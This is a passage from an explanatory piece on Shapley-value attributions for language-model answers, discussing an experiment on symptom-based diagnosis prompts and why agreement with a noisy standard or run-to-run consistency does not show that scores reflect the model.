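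Their experiment used GPT-4.1 mini at a temperature of 0.2, which allows only modest randomness. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms, which were the parts, and asked for the most likely disease. A masked prompt's value was the similarity between its answer and the full prompt's answer, after a separate model had turned both into vectors. Naudot and colleagues used the Shapley values with new answers as the standard. The stored-answer version stayed closest to this standard as the number of symptoms changed, leave-one-out fluctuated most, and a window of three symptoms fell in between.

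This standard is noisy, and the closest match to it is the same method with fewer random draws. The result therefore measures how well approximations reproduce a Shapley calculation, not whether the scores describe the model. The comparison is also lenient because it uses cosine similarity, which is 0.71 for the scores 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 even though they rank the parts in opposite orders.

Averaging several answers for each mask reduces the noise, and storing the averages keeps the sum exact. If a model reports probabilities, users can avoid random answers by measuring the probability of one fixed response, as ContextCite does. They should still repeat the explanation with new random masks and report how much the scores vary. Large variation is a good reason to distrust the scores, but small variation is much weaker evidence for them, because a method can be consistent without reflecting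 what the model does. For example, scoring words by alphabetical order would give the same result on every run, and two programs that did this would always agree.
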